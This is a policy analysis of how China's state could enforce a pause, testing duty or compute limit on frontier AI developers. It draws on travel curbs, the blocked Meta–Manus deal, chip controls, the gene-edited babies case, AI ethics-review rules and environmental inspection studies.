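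Neither state directors nor Party committees have an obvious connection to model training. A state director relies on board papers from managers, who can describe a training run in many ways. A Party committee might be more useful, because some of its members are engineers who would hear about a forbidden run long before any inspector did. However, no documented case shows a committee reporting on research in this way.

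### Travel limits on researchers

For several years officials have required university scientists in sensitive fields and executives of state companies to get permission before travelling abroad. They have now extended the requirement to private AI companies. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to possible state secrets, according to Singer and Sheehan. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, also screened investors before they could meet its management, and told headhunters not to approach its employees.

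In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. New State Council rules then broadened the legal basis for travel curbs by allowing officials, from 15 September, to stop citizens from leaving if those citizens endangered China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Anyone who breaks the law abroad in a way that harms national security can also be barred from leaving for six months to three years after returning. A provincial government can impose this ban after an embassy has verified the facts, as HRIC (2026), the newsletter of the group Human Rights in China, explained.

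By late September, officials were telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for a short holiday, according to Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！* (2026) ("Ever wider control"), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. It was not a complete ban, but Bloomberg's sources expected the list of people covered to grow.

The travel limits are meant to keep knowledge in China, but they would also help to enforce a pause, because researchers who can't leave can't continue forbidden work in another country. Officials can also punish individuals who disobey by withdrawing their permission to travel. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) ("They fear technology leaks") notes that the limits could backfire over time by persuading ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. The limits also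 don't restrict what employers can have researchers work on inside China.

### How Beijing reversed the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research largely on its own. A Chinese team launched it in March 2025 and raised $75 million the next month in a round led by Benchmark, an American investor. A few months later the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed most of its roughly 120 staff in China (宋, 2026, *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*, "Manus is independent but missed the window for agents"). On 29 December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

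China's Ministry of Commerce announced an assessment of Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. During the review, officials reportedly barred Manus executives from leaving China, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta's US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reported that the NDRC's one-line statement did not name Meta.

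The NDRC and MOFCOM jointly run the review of foreign investments that affect national security. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Kenneth Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer's account of the case, describes three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, the last of which officials can extend. They can approve a deal, attach conditions, or prohibit it and order the parties to undo it. They define control broadly enough to include influence over a company's staff or technology. Manus's move to Singapore did not protect it because officials look at where a company's technology, people and data came from, wherever it is registered. Zhou thinks the Manus case was probably the first publicly known prohibition of a foreign takeover in Chinese AI.

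Undoing the deal took about four months. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought the company back for $2 billion, and it resumed independent operations under its three founders on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* ("Manus formally resumes independent operation with its founders back in charge", 2026). Manus also deleted data that some users had generated since the day Meta announced the purchase.

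The Manus order was an impressive use of power against a Singapore company and its American buyer, Meta. Beijing could reach the founders in person, and Meta had reason to cooperate because it earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024. But officials acted only after Manus had moved abroad, dismissed its Chinese staff and found a buyer. It was August 2026 before the NDRC published draft rules requiring companies to report at each stage of an overseas investment. The order also concerned who owned Manus and placed no limit on what it could build. Manus did not train frontier models anyway, since it built its product on models made by others.

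### Chips and state money

Officials can also affect what a company can train by controlling which chips it buys. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for China. Several companies that had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips told their suppliers to stop work. Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese chips and did not issue the order for safety reasons.

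A year later officials were more permissive. Two people told The Information that MIIT had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many of Nvidia's newer RTX Pro 5500 chips they planned to buy, and had told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases, as summarised in *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). By October Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered more than 3 million of the chips, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026). Nvidia could not guarantee delivery.

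The size of the orders suggests that the companies still wanted Nvidia's chips and had been waiting for permission to buy them. This is evidence that a compute limit could work, because it shows that the largest companies will obey an instruction that hurts their research. But a restriction on buying chips is easier to enforce than a limit on training, because large imports have to pass through customs. A training limit would also have to cover the chips a company already owns and any it rents abroad.

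State money is a gentler way to influence companies. Singer and Sheehan found that the government set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and later directed this system toward AI. In early 2025 it added an $8.2 billion AI fund. In March 2025, city-owned investment companies from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about $250 million in Zhipu.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres, but only if they ran on Chinese chips. A province could attach a safety condition to such a subsidy in the same way. But a company that ignored the condition would lose only the discount, and a city that owns part of a laboratory has a financial reason to want the laboratory to grow.

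### The case for company autonomy

The companies are more independent than this list of levers might suggest, because a ministry can't stop their work by cancelling a grant. The hedge fund High-Flyer started DeepSeek and paid for its early work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but the American embargo on advanced chips was. Moonshot raised money from Alibaba and other private investors, and Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

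The state also did not choose private AI companies' goals. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence and wanted AI mainly as a tool. DeepSeek and Moonshot have nevertheless named general intelligence as their aim. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders also seem to have been surprised by how good DeepSeek's R1 model was. This would make a pause harder to enforce, because officials would have to notice another company like DeepSeek before it reached the frontier.

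The ministries also need the companies' knowledge, which gives the companies some influence over the rules. The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required all training data and every answer to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars criticised the draft in public, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version three months later was much softer. Beijing badly wanted Chinese developers to catch up at the time, and it probably wouldn't have made the same concessions in 2021.

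The leaders' ambitions may protect the companies more than any of this. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to comment on the government's annual work report in January 2025, and officials who want a company to beat its American rivals will hesitate to punish it. But the government also supervises national champions more closely. Singer and Sheehan expect companies that once set their own frontier safety policies to be more careful now about departing from what the Party seems to want.

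Most of these arguments show that companies take the initiative when Beijing has no objection, but not that a company could refuse a direct order. Even Didi, which had ignored a suggestion, complied once the CAC took formal action. Moving abroad is the only real way to escape state control, and the Manus case gives founders who want that freedom a reason to leave before they build anything valuable.

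### The December 2024 safety pledge

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance that MIIT guides. The companies promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about the models' abilities and limits, and to set up internal structures for safety. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure and to take precautions with open-source releases.

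Much of this closely followed the pledge that sixteen companies, mostly Western, had made at a summit in Seoul that May. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) showed the overlap by comparing the texts. The main difference was that the Seoul pledge centred on red lines. Its signatories agreed to identify dangerous levels of ability and to plan what they would do if a model reached one. Singer suggested that Beijing might have found red lines too restrictive when it was trying to reassure companies after the crackdown.

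The signatories have published little that outsiders could use to check whether they kept their promises. In a September 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported safety tests and acknowledged that the open version was easier to misuse without the company's added protections. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud business safety grades in the D range, close to those of Meta and xAI. None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework setting out danger thresholds, although Zhipu had promised one in Seoul.

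This is weak evidence about enforcement because the pledge was voluntary and MIIT made no visible effort to demand more. However, Singer points out that earlier pledges from the same alliance became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so MIIT's involvement may be an early sign of regulation.

### Stopping a listing and steering research

The Chinese state has an excellent record of controlling visible corporate actions such as stock market listings, but almost no record of controlling research inside laboratories. A listing has a date, a prospectus and an exchange that can refuse it, so any attempt to go ahead without permission would be public. Research consists of thousands of small choices about data, methods and experiments, most of which never reach the chief executive, let alone a regulator.

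A pause on frontier training would resemble a blocked listing in that the government would have only a few companies to control. About ten could attempt a frontier run, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Their executives need official approval to leave the country, and the government can have their apps removed from stores in two days. An explicit order from China's top leaders to shut down the largest runs would probably take effect within a week. The small experiments that make the next run cheaper would be much harder to stop, because they need few chips and look like ordinary engineering.

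A testing duty would be easier to meet in form only. A laboratory could run the required tests and file a report without changing how it trained its models, much as the platforms in Schaefer's account promised improvements until the regulator left them alone. Officials could make this riskier by holding named researchers responsible for the results, but they would still need someone who could tell a rigorous test from a cursory one.

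The CAC has begun to ask questions about what laboratories do out of public view. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that the agency was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude. An investigator can check that from network records. To find out whether a team has secretly resumed work on a forbidden model, the investigator would have to understand the research or persuade someone on the team to talk.

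## Oversight of researchers after the gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his small team had edited in private when they were embryos. Official guidelines prohibited the experiment and dozens of people knew about it, but nobody stopped it. China then spent more than seven years rewriting its rules for life-science research. In April 2026 it extended one of the main tools, review by ethics committees, to AI.

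### How the experiment went ahead

He Jiankui taught at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and ran a gene-sequencing company. The central government had picked him for its Thousand Talents programme, which recruits promising scientists. In 2016 he set out to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter immune cells, in the embryos of couples in which the man had the virus. Most scientists consider editing embryos far more serious than editing a patient's own cells, because a person born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to their children.

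Since 2003, guidelines from the science and health ministries had ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo. But *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) points out that they were not legally binding. They also set no specific punishment. Other rules required an ethics committee to approve research on people, and in practice the main barrier was one such committee at one hospital.

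*The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) describes the application that He Jiankui made to the ethics committee of a private hospital in Shenzhen in March 2017. The application bore seven signatures, and the committee's chairman had once been a director of He Jiankui's company. After the news broke, the hospital said that the committee had never met to discuss the experiment. Its members denied signing, although China Daily noted that the signatures looked like theirs. Official investigators concluded that the approval was forged. They also found that the committee had never registered with the city's health authorities, according to BioEdge's *He Jiankui fired, accused of forging ethics review*. Either the committee approved an experiment that the guidelines prohibited, or the signatures were forged and nobody outside the team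 checked them for twenty months.

The team recruited eight couples. Men with HIV could not legally have fertility treatment, so other people took the blood tests for them, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). Two women became pregnant and had three babies between them.

He Jiankui's publicist later counted about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected something about the experiment. They included a Nobel laureate and several other American scientists, some of whom argued against the experiment but did not report it. He Jiankui wrote in a text message that he had discussed when to announce the births with a "mayor", whom two of his associates identified as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. The Harvard geneticist George Church told Cohen that the Chinese government must have known everything,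 given how much it monitors. This seems too strong, since a district official can know something that Beijing doesn't. Most of those who knew had little reason to tell a regulator, and it was not obvious which one they should tell.

The authorities had one late chance to notice. Researchers are supposed to register a trial before recruiting anyone, but He Jiankui applied to China's clinical trial registry only weeks before the announcement. The registry rejected the application on 8 November and asked about the ethics review, according to Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*. It was too late to prevent the pregnancies, and no public action followed. An American journalist then found the registry entry and published the story on 26 November. The website of *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, first celebrated a "historical breakthrough", then deleted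 the article.

Within three days, the government had ordered the team to stop work, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reported. The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. On 30 December that year, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). Two collaborators received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, because China had no law that made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The trial was closed to the public and the investigators never published their evidence of forgery, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone else was also to blame.

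### Seven years of new rules

The State Council issued the first new rules in May 2019. They regulate human genetic resources, such as tissue samples and genetic data, and penalize institutions that misuse them, but have little to do with embryos. The science ministry had submitted a draft in January 2016, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025), so the scandal may have sped up the regulations but did not cause them. The government has since proposed relaxing the detailed rules, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *Han Kun Newsletter* (2026).

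The legislature responded to the experiment more directly in 2020. In May it added an article to the Civil Code on research with human genes and embryos. The Biosecurity Law, which followed in October, set fines for prohibited biological research and allowed officials to revoke a researcher's professional certificates. Earlier breaches had often led only to a warning. In December the legislature made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The new offence took effect in March 2021, 27 months after the scandal. It also covers licensed doctors, who could not have committed the crime for which He Jiankui went to prison.

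In February 2023 the National Health Commission and three other agencies rewrote the rules on ethics review to cover more kinds of research, including gene editing. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, objected that the new rules still did not deal properly with private ventures and research outside conventional institutions. Later that year the science ministry issued measures on ethics review for all of science and technology. The AI rules of 2026 are based on those measures.

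In July 2024, the medical branch of a new national ethics committee issued a guideline that called any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" for now. The guideline also set out the conditions under which China might later permit such research. Zou and colleagues thought its tone was friendlier to innovation than earlier policies had been.

The most complete set of rules is the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), usually known as Order 818, which covers new biomedical technologies and came into force on 1 May 2026. Companies may sponsor experiments with new treatments, but only hospitals in the top official grade may carry them out. The hospital needs approval from a scientific committee and an ethics committee, and must then file the project with the National Health Commission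 within five working days. The commission has experts assess filed projects and must order a hospital to end any that pose major risks. Local inspectors may enter the site, copy records and seal equipment. Officials must reward people whose reports of violations prove true.

The penalties for prohibited research are much harsher than those in the old guidelines. A hospital can be fined up to 10 million yuan, or twenty times its illegal earnings if those reach 1 million yuan, and loses the right to do research in this field for five years. The people responsible face bans of ten years to life.

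Order 818 also promotes the industry it restrains. A favourable commentary, the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* (2025), described the order as both an engine and a brake. A new treatment used to need approval as a drug or medical device, which typically took five to eight years, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm. Hospitals can now offer some treatments commercially with the health commission's approval instead.

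### Whether practice changed

Chinese lawmakers acted quickly, in the judgement of Zou and colleagues, and turned weak administrative rules into laws with real penalties. No second case of edited babies in China has come to light, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The first case became known because He Jiankui wanted the credit for it, and a researcher who kept quiet might not be discovered.

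He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and opened a gene therapy laboratory in Beijing that year. In 2023 he proposed editing mouse embryos, and later human embryos that could not develop into babies, to look for protection against Alzheimer's disease. The authorities had banned him for life from fertility services and public research funding, but not from privately funded research. His return therefore exposed a gap in the punishment and does not show that he defied it.

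Critics think the underlying problems remain. Chen and colleagues argued in 2021 that the reforms had not fundamentally changed the culture behind the experiment, a culture in which the state rewarded scientists for "world firsts" and asked few questions. Zou and colleagues report a Chinese professor's complaint that members of hospital ethics committees often hold other posts in the same hospital and serve without training. They add that several agencies share responsibility for overseeing gene editing, and none is clearly in charge.

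A death in Shanghai supports the critics. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died a week after doctors injected her with an experimental gene-editing treatment for a developmental disorder that did not threaten her life. Her parents had raised $860,000 towards the cost. The hospital allowed the trial under a provision that required no approval from national regulators, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene therapy trial characterised by hype and hubris ends in a child's death*. An ethics committee did review the experiment, but it approved the treatment without seeing test results showing moderate to severe liver damage in four monkeys, as Live Science reported. The consent form did not warn that the girl might die, according to Ara's *Chinese researchers hid the death of a girl after experimental gene therapy*.

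Two days after the death, the committee concluded that the treatment had definitely played a part. The public heard nothing about the death for sixteen months. During that time the researchers published related animal studies in *Nature* without mentioning it, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). In July 2026 Retraction Watch (2026), an American site that investigates scientific misconduct, and the journal *Science* broke the story. The medical school behind the research then promised a "comprehensive investigation" (Travis, 2026, *Chinese university launches probe into girl's gene-editing death*). By November a scientist had lost his job, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. As in 2018, the hospital was the only checkpoint, foreign journalists exposed the failure, and punishment came afterwards.

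The trial took place before Order 818 came into force, so it is better evidence about the old system than the new one. The hospital would now have to suspend a trial after a severe reaction and report its decision to Beijing within five working days. But a hospital that fails to report is first ordered to correct the failure, and is fined only if it ignores that order. The fine is 20,000 to 50,000 yuan, at most about $7,000. Concealing trial records carries a larger fine, up to 500,000 yuan, and can lead to a two-year ban for the people responsible.

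Officials have found it even harder to control clinics that sell treatments for profit. In 2012 the health ministry ordered clinics using stem cells to register and to stop unapproved treatments. Months later none had registered, according to Scudellari, in *China's Black Market Stem Cells*. In March 2025 officials in Jinan ordered a mid-ranking hospital to stop giving tumour patients unauthorised cell therapy, according to Global Times' *Hospital in E. China halted for unauthorized use of cell therapy*. In Changsha, police and health officials raided a rented house where an illegal surrogacy agency had installed an operating room, a laboratory and 16 beds. The authorities fined six organisers from this and a second agency 158 million yuan, Sixth Tone reported. Some in the industry expect Order 818 to wipe out this grey market, according to Sami (2026), in *China's new IIT rules expected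 to wipe out 'gray market'*, but it is too early to know.

The American scientists who knew about the edited babies also kept quiet, and an 18-year-old's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 exposed similar failings in the United States. Still, the Chinese record suggests that the state firmly forbids one act that almost nobody wants to defend, while its supervision of popular and profitable research remains patchy.

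### How ethics review reached AI

On 3 April 2026 MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI, which took effect immediately. Unlike the CAC's filing system, the measures require a developer to apply for review of the research itself, before it has a product to launch. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives a full translation.

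The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. This is broad enough to include any frontier model. But the measures set no threshold for computing power or ability, and the head of each project has to apply, so a laboratory first decides whether its own work qualifies.

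Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies working on AI must set up ethics committees that include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Under the general measures of 2023, a committee needs at least seven members, some from outside the organisation. At least five must attend each review meeting. An organisation without a suitable committee can pay an approved service centre to do the review.

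The applicant describes the project's aims, funding, algorithms, data, testing methods and risks, and provides an emergency plan. The committee considers, among other things, whether people can control the system and intervene in how it runs. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It must then review the project again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end it if the risks change. Two committee members can handle the review if the risk is no greater than in daily life.

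Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, which again takes up to 30 days. The current list has three kinds:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

A chatbot built on a frontier model would probably fall into the second group. Under Article 26, however, outside experts may not be needed if a project already goes through filing or registration under the generative AI rules and that process covers compliance with ethical requirements. Developers of the best-known chatbots could therefore avoid the second review. A model that can hack or deceive would not be on the list for that reason alone, although MIIT and the science ministry can add to the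 list at any time.

The measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers violations to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data and scientific progress. The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress punishes unethical research largely by withdrawing public money and barring people from publicly funded projects. This would hurt a university laboratory far more than a company such as DeepSeek, which grew with funding from a hedge fund. No clause resembles the lifetime bans in Order 818.

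### What carries over to frontier AI

China tightened its life-science rules after a public scandal. It has had no comparable scandal over frontier AI, which may be partly why its AI measures are so mild. A serious accident could change this quickly, but even after worldwide outrage over the gene-edited babies, China took more than two years to create a single criminal offence and more than seven to bring a full system of filing and penalties into force. Officials could order an emergency halt to AI training much sooner, but they would be relying on political pressure until new laws took effect.

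Responsibility falls on the institution in both fields, and this may work worse for AI. A hospital has many purposes besides any one experiment, but a frontier laboratory exists to build more capable models, so its committee would have to tell its own employer to stop. A committee that reviews approved work once a year would also miss most of what happens, because laboratories release new models every few months. But training a frontier model takes far more equipment and staff than He Jiankui's experiment did, so it would be harder to hide from anyone looking for it.

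Frontier AI differs from heritable gene editing most in who supports it. Shine's *Geneticist draws the ire of scientists* reported that more than 100 Chinese scientists publicly condemned the 2018 experiment within days, and that two national scientific societies joined them. No ministry or industry needed the experiment to continue. Investors, ministries and city governments support frontier AI, so politically it looks much more like gene therapy in general than like heritable editing. The Shanghai case is therefore the better guide to how ethics committees would treat it.

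The new committees could help enforce a testing duty. They already have to review projects before work begins, and MIIT could require them to see the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It could also add frontier models to the list for outside review and remove the Article 26 exemption for them. But without independent testers, a committee would have to rely on what the developer told it, much as the Shanghai committee did when it approved a treatment without the monkey results.

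To enforce a compute limit, the government could add a question to the application form about how much computation a project will use, but somebody would still have to check the answer. Order 818 would help more than the AI measures with a development pause, because a lifetime ban would matter a great deal to a researcher in their thirties, while a fine of 10 million yuan means little to Alibaba. Such a ban would need a definition of the forbidden act, and training a more capable model is much harder to define than implanting an edited embryo.

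Even a stronger version of the AI measures would depend heavily on local officials. Private companies seeking outside review apply to an office that their provincial government chooses, and that office organises the experts. In DeepSeek's case, the provincial government would be Zhejiang's, which also screened the company's investors and warned headhunters away from its staff.

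## Central inspections and evasion by local governments

Zhejiang's officials protect DeepSeek's secrets willingly, because the province wants the company to succeed as much as Beijing does. A restraint commitment would require those officials to hold the company back. Beijing has given local governments many orders that go against their interests, most often about pollution. It set limits for factories that paid local taxes and employed local people, then relied on local officials to enforce them and report the results. Economists have since compared those reports with satellite readings and automatic monitors. Their studies are the best available evidence of how far cities and provinces carry out such orders.

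### Blue-sky days

For years Beijing judged city governments partly by their number of "blue-sky days", on which an index of air pollution stayed below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, set out how the scoring worked from 2006 to 2010. Air quality was worth up to 20 points in a city's annual environmental grade:

points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 0.30) ÷ 0.55

A city earned no points if fewer than 30% of its days were blue-sky days, and full marks if at least 85% were, or about 310 days a year. Between those thresholds, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. A day with a pollution reading of 101 earned no more than a day at 300, so the easiest way to raise the score was to slightly lower the recorded readings on days that had just missed the cutoff.

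Ghanem and Zhang looked for signs of false reporting in confidential daily records from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. Cities can't fully control their air quality, so honest records should show about as many days just above the blue-sky cutoff as just below it. In about half the cities, they didn't. The imbalance appeared in the figures for PM10, the particulate pollution that usually kept a day from counting as blue-sky, but not in those for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely did. Suspicious readings were more likely on clear days with little wind, when residents had less reason to doubt them.

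The method can't prove that anyone in a particular city changed a number. But factory closures on bad days, the obvious innocent explanation, don't fit the pattern well, because they would push more days below the line without leaving a sudden gap just above it. A later paper, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimates that officials manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days that Beijing reported each year.

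A compute limit would create the same kind of threshold. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer whose training run slightly exceeded it would have a strong incentive to report a figure just below it, and a city government that had helped pay for the chips would have little reason to check.

### What an inspection team does

In late 2015 the leadership began sending its own environmental inspectors to the provinces. Xinhua reported in August 2026 that the inspectors had covered all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland three times and passed on 380,000 complaints from the public.

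Under the inspection rules that the Party and the State Council issued in 2019, a serving or recently retired official with the rank of minister or provincial governor led each team, and a vice-minister from the environment ministry served as deputy. The leader's rank matters because a junior official from Beijing would struggle to question a governor. Most of the other members came from the ministry's own inspectorates, and none could inspect their home region. Revised rules in 2025 put the group that runs the inspections directly under the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the Party's top leaders (Xinhua, 2025).

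An inspection team usually stays about a month. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) reports that provinces in the first round generally got only a few days' notice. The team interviews the province's leaders one by one, copies files and minutes of meetings, and visits factories unannounced. It also opens a telephone hotline and a postbox for complaints, which it passes to the local authorities. They are supposed to act on the complaints before the team leaves.

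In May and June 2026, seven central environmental inspection teams spent a month in seven provincial-level regions, including Guangdong and Xinjiang, and received 34,896 complaints. After discarding invalid complaints and merging duplicates, they passed 20,154 to local authorities, who had dealt with 12,059 of them at least in part by the time the teams left, according to the environment ministry. Other inspections target ministries or particular kinds of site. In October, two teams went to the housing and agriculture ministries, and three others began two-week searches for pollution in caves, sinkholes and valleys, as Xinhua's *China deploys five teams for latest batch of environmental inspections* (2026) reported.

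The fines on companies were fairly small. Karplus and Wu count more than 29,000 companies penalized in the first round of inspections, with fines totaling 1.4 billion yuan. That is about 48,000 yuan ($7,700) each, which few factory owners would notice. The authorities also detained 1,527 people and punished almost 18,000 officials. The risk of being punished themselves gave local officials more reason to worry than a fine on a local factory did.

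Later rounds were gentler, or at least more selective. The second, which ended in 2022, led to 3,371 people being punished, according to Xinhua's *China tightens accountability for officials regarding ecological, environmental damage* (2026). The same report describes revised rules that make officials liable for life for serious environmental damage and extend to the heads of development zones and state-owned companies. But a Party personnel official stressed that punishment shouldn't "dampen officials' enthusiasm for work".

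After the team leaves, it writes a report for the central leadership. The province must then draw up a plan to fix each problem and publish its progress. The Party's Organisation Department, which manages senior appointments, uses the results when it decides on promotions. The inspection office follows up with spot checks, and teams have returned to some provinces to see what changed. The ministry's combined totals for the first round and its return visits are more than 40,000 companies fined and over 150,000 violations dealt with (Hou 2025, *New guideline bolsters green inspections*).

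Much of the follow-up still depends on the local government's own account, though inspectors can check a sample of its claims. The Shanghai Municipal Government, for example, reported that it had closed all 3,076 complaints from its latest inspection, though some only "in stages", and had concluded four cases against officials.

### What happened to the pollution

Karplus and Wu measured how the first round of inspections affected sulphur dioxide, a gas that coal power plants emit. They used hourly readings from the public air monitors nearest to 973 plants in 89 cities and compared the plants under inspection with similar plants elsewhere. Sulphur dioxide fell by roughly a quarter while the inspectors were present, then returned to its original level within two to three months after they left. Karplus and Wu later revised the size of the fall, so the pattern matters more here than the exact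 figure.

The reason is probably how plants remove the gas. Most have a scrubber, a device that cleans the smoke before it leaves the chimney. By one estimate, running it costs about a quarter of a generator's profit margin. A manager can switch it on for the inspectors and turn it down when they leave. Managers don't seem to have learned anything from the inspections, since they already had the equipment and knew how to use it. Beijing could have seen the pollution return, because its own monitors were recording it.

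Plants that answered to the central government went back to polluting sooner than plants that answered to the city. A city environment bureau has little power over a company whose managers outrank the mayor, so after the central inspectors left, no local official could make these plants comply.

Other researchers disagree about how well the inspections worked. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that PM10 and sulphur dioxide levels stayed lower after the first round. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found that dust and carbon monoxide fell but sulphur dioxide did not fall significantly. Feng and colleagues studied air quality across whole cities, which may have been improving for other reasons. Karplus and Wu's readings are better evidence about enforcement because they come from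 close to the plants that inspectors were targeting, though they cover only one industry in six provinces.

Permanent monitors can keep measuring emissions after inspectors leave, but their readings may not be reliable. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) tested whether plants' own monitors could be trusted. In July 2014 Beijing halved the permitted concentration of sulphur dioxide in power-plant smoke to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places. In "key regions", mostly around the largest cities, it cut the limit to 50. Plants had to publish hourly readings from monitors in their chimneys. The study compared these readings with NASA satellite measurements over 35 relatively isolated plants, where pollution from other sources was less likely to distort the comparison.

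| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Fall in plants' own readings | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most places | 200 | About 28% | About 19% |
| Key regions | 50 | About 40% | None |

The plants under the strictest limit reported the largest improvement, but satellite data showed none. Some managers may have falsified or left out readings, and others may have shifted work to boilers that had no monitor. Managers had a clear incentive to falsify data, because the penalties for doing so had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit. The result is less certain for the key regions, which provided only about a fifth of the observations.

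Automatic monitoring of city air worked much better. Before 2012, local environment bureaus collected the readings and sent them to Beijing, which did not validate them. Over the next two years, Beijing connected the monitors to a national network that gave it the data in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compares readings from 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities shortly before and after the exact date each city switched.

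Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, more than a third of the average level afterwards. The PM10 instruments hadn't changed, and satellites showed no sudden change in the air. Most likely, local officials had been under-reporting pollution and could no longer do so easily. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could test individually, 33 showed clear signs of under-reporting, and it was worse in poorer and more polluted places.

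Local officials still found ways to interfere. In Xi'an in 2016, environmental officials stuffed cotton into air monitors to filter out the dust, and a court later convicted them. A State Council regulation that took effect in January 2026 again lists the quality of monitoring data among its aims. Even so, fine-particle pollution fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020, as plants installed better equipment and cities replaced coal boilers. Reversing those changes would have been harder than switching off a scrubber.

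Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can stop a run and later resume from the last copy. A laboratory in the middle of a forbidden 100-day run could halt for a month while inspectors were in the city and still finish in 130 days. Inspectors would do better to be stationed permanently at the laboratory, or to receive continuous data that neither the company nor the city government could alter.

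Inspectors would also get little help from the public. Neighbours complain about factories they can smell, but they can't tell what a data centre is computing. Tips would have to come from employees or rival companies, and a company that had stopped its own training would have a strong motive to report a rival that hadn't.

### Why Beijing closes whole industries

When targets and inspections fail, the authorities often shut every factory of a given type, including the clean ones. In early 2015 the environment ministry rebuked the government of Linyi, an industrial city in Shandong, over the city's pollution. Linyi shut dozens of factories within days, and the Chinese press reported that about 60,000 jobs were affected.

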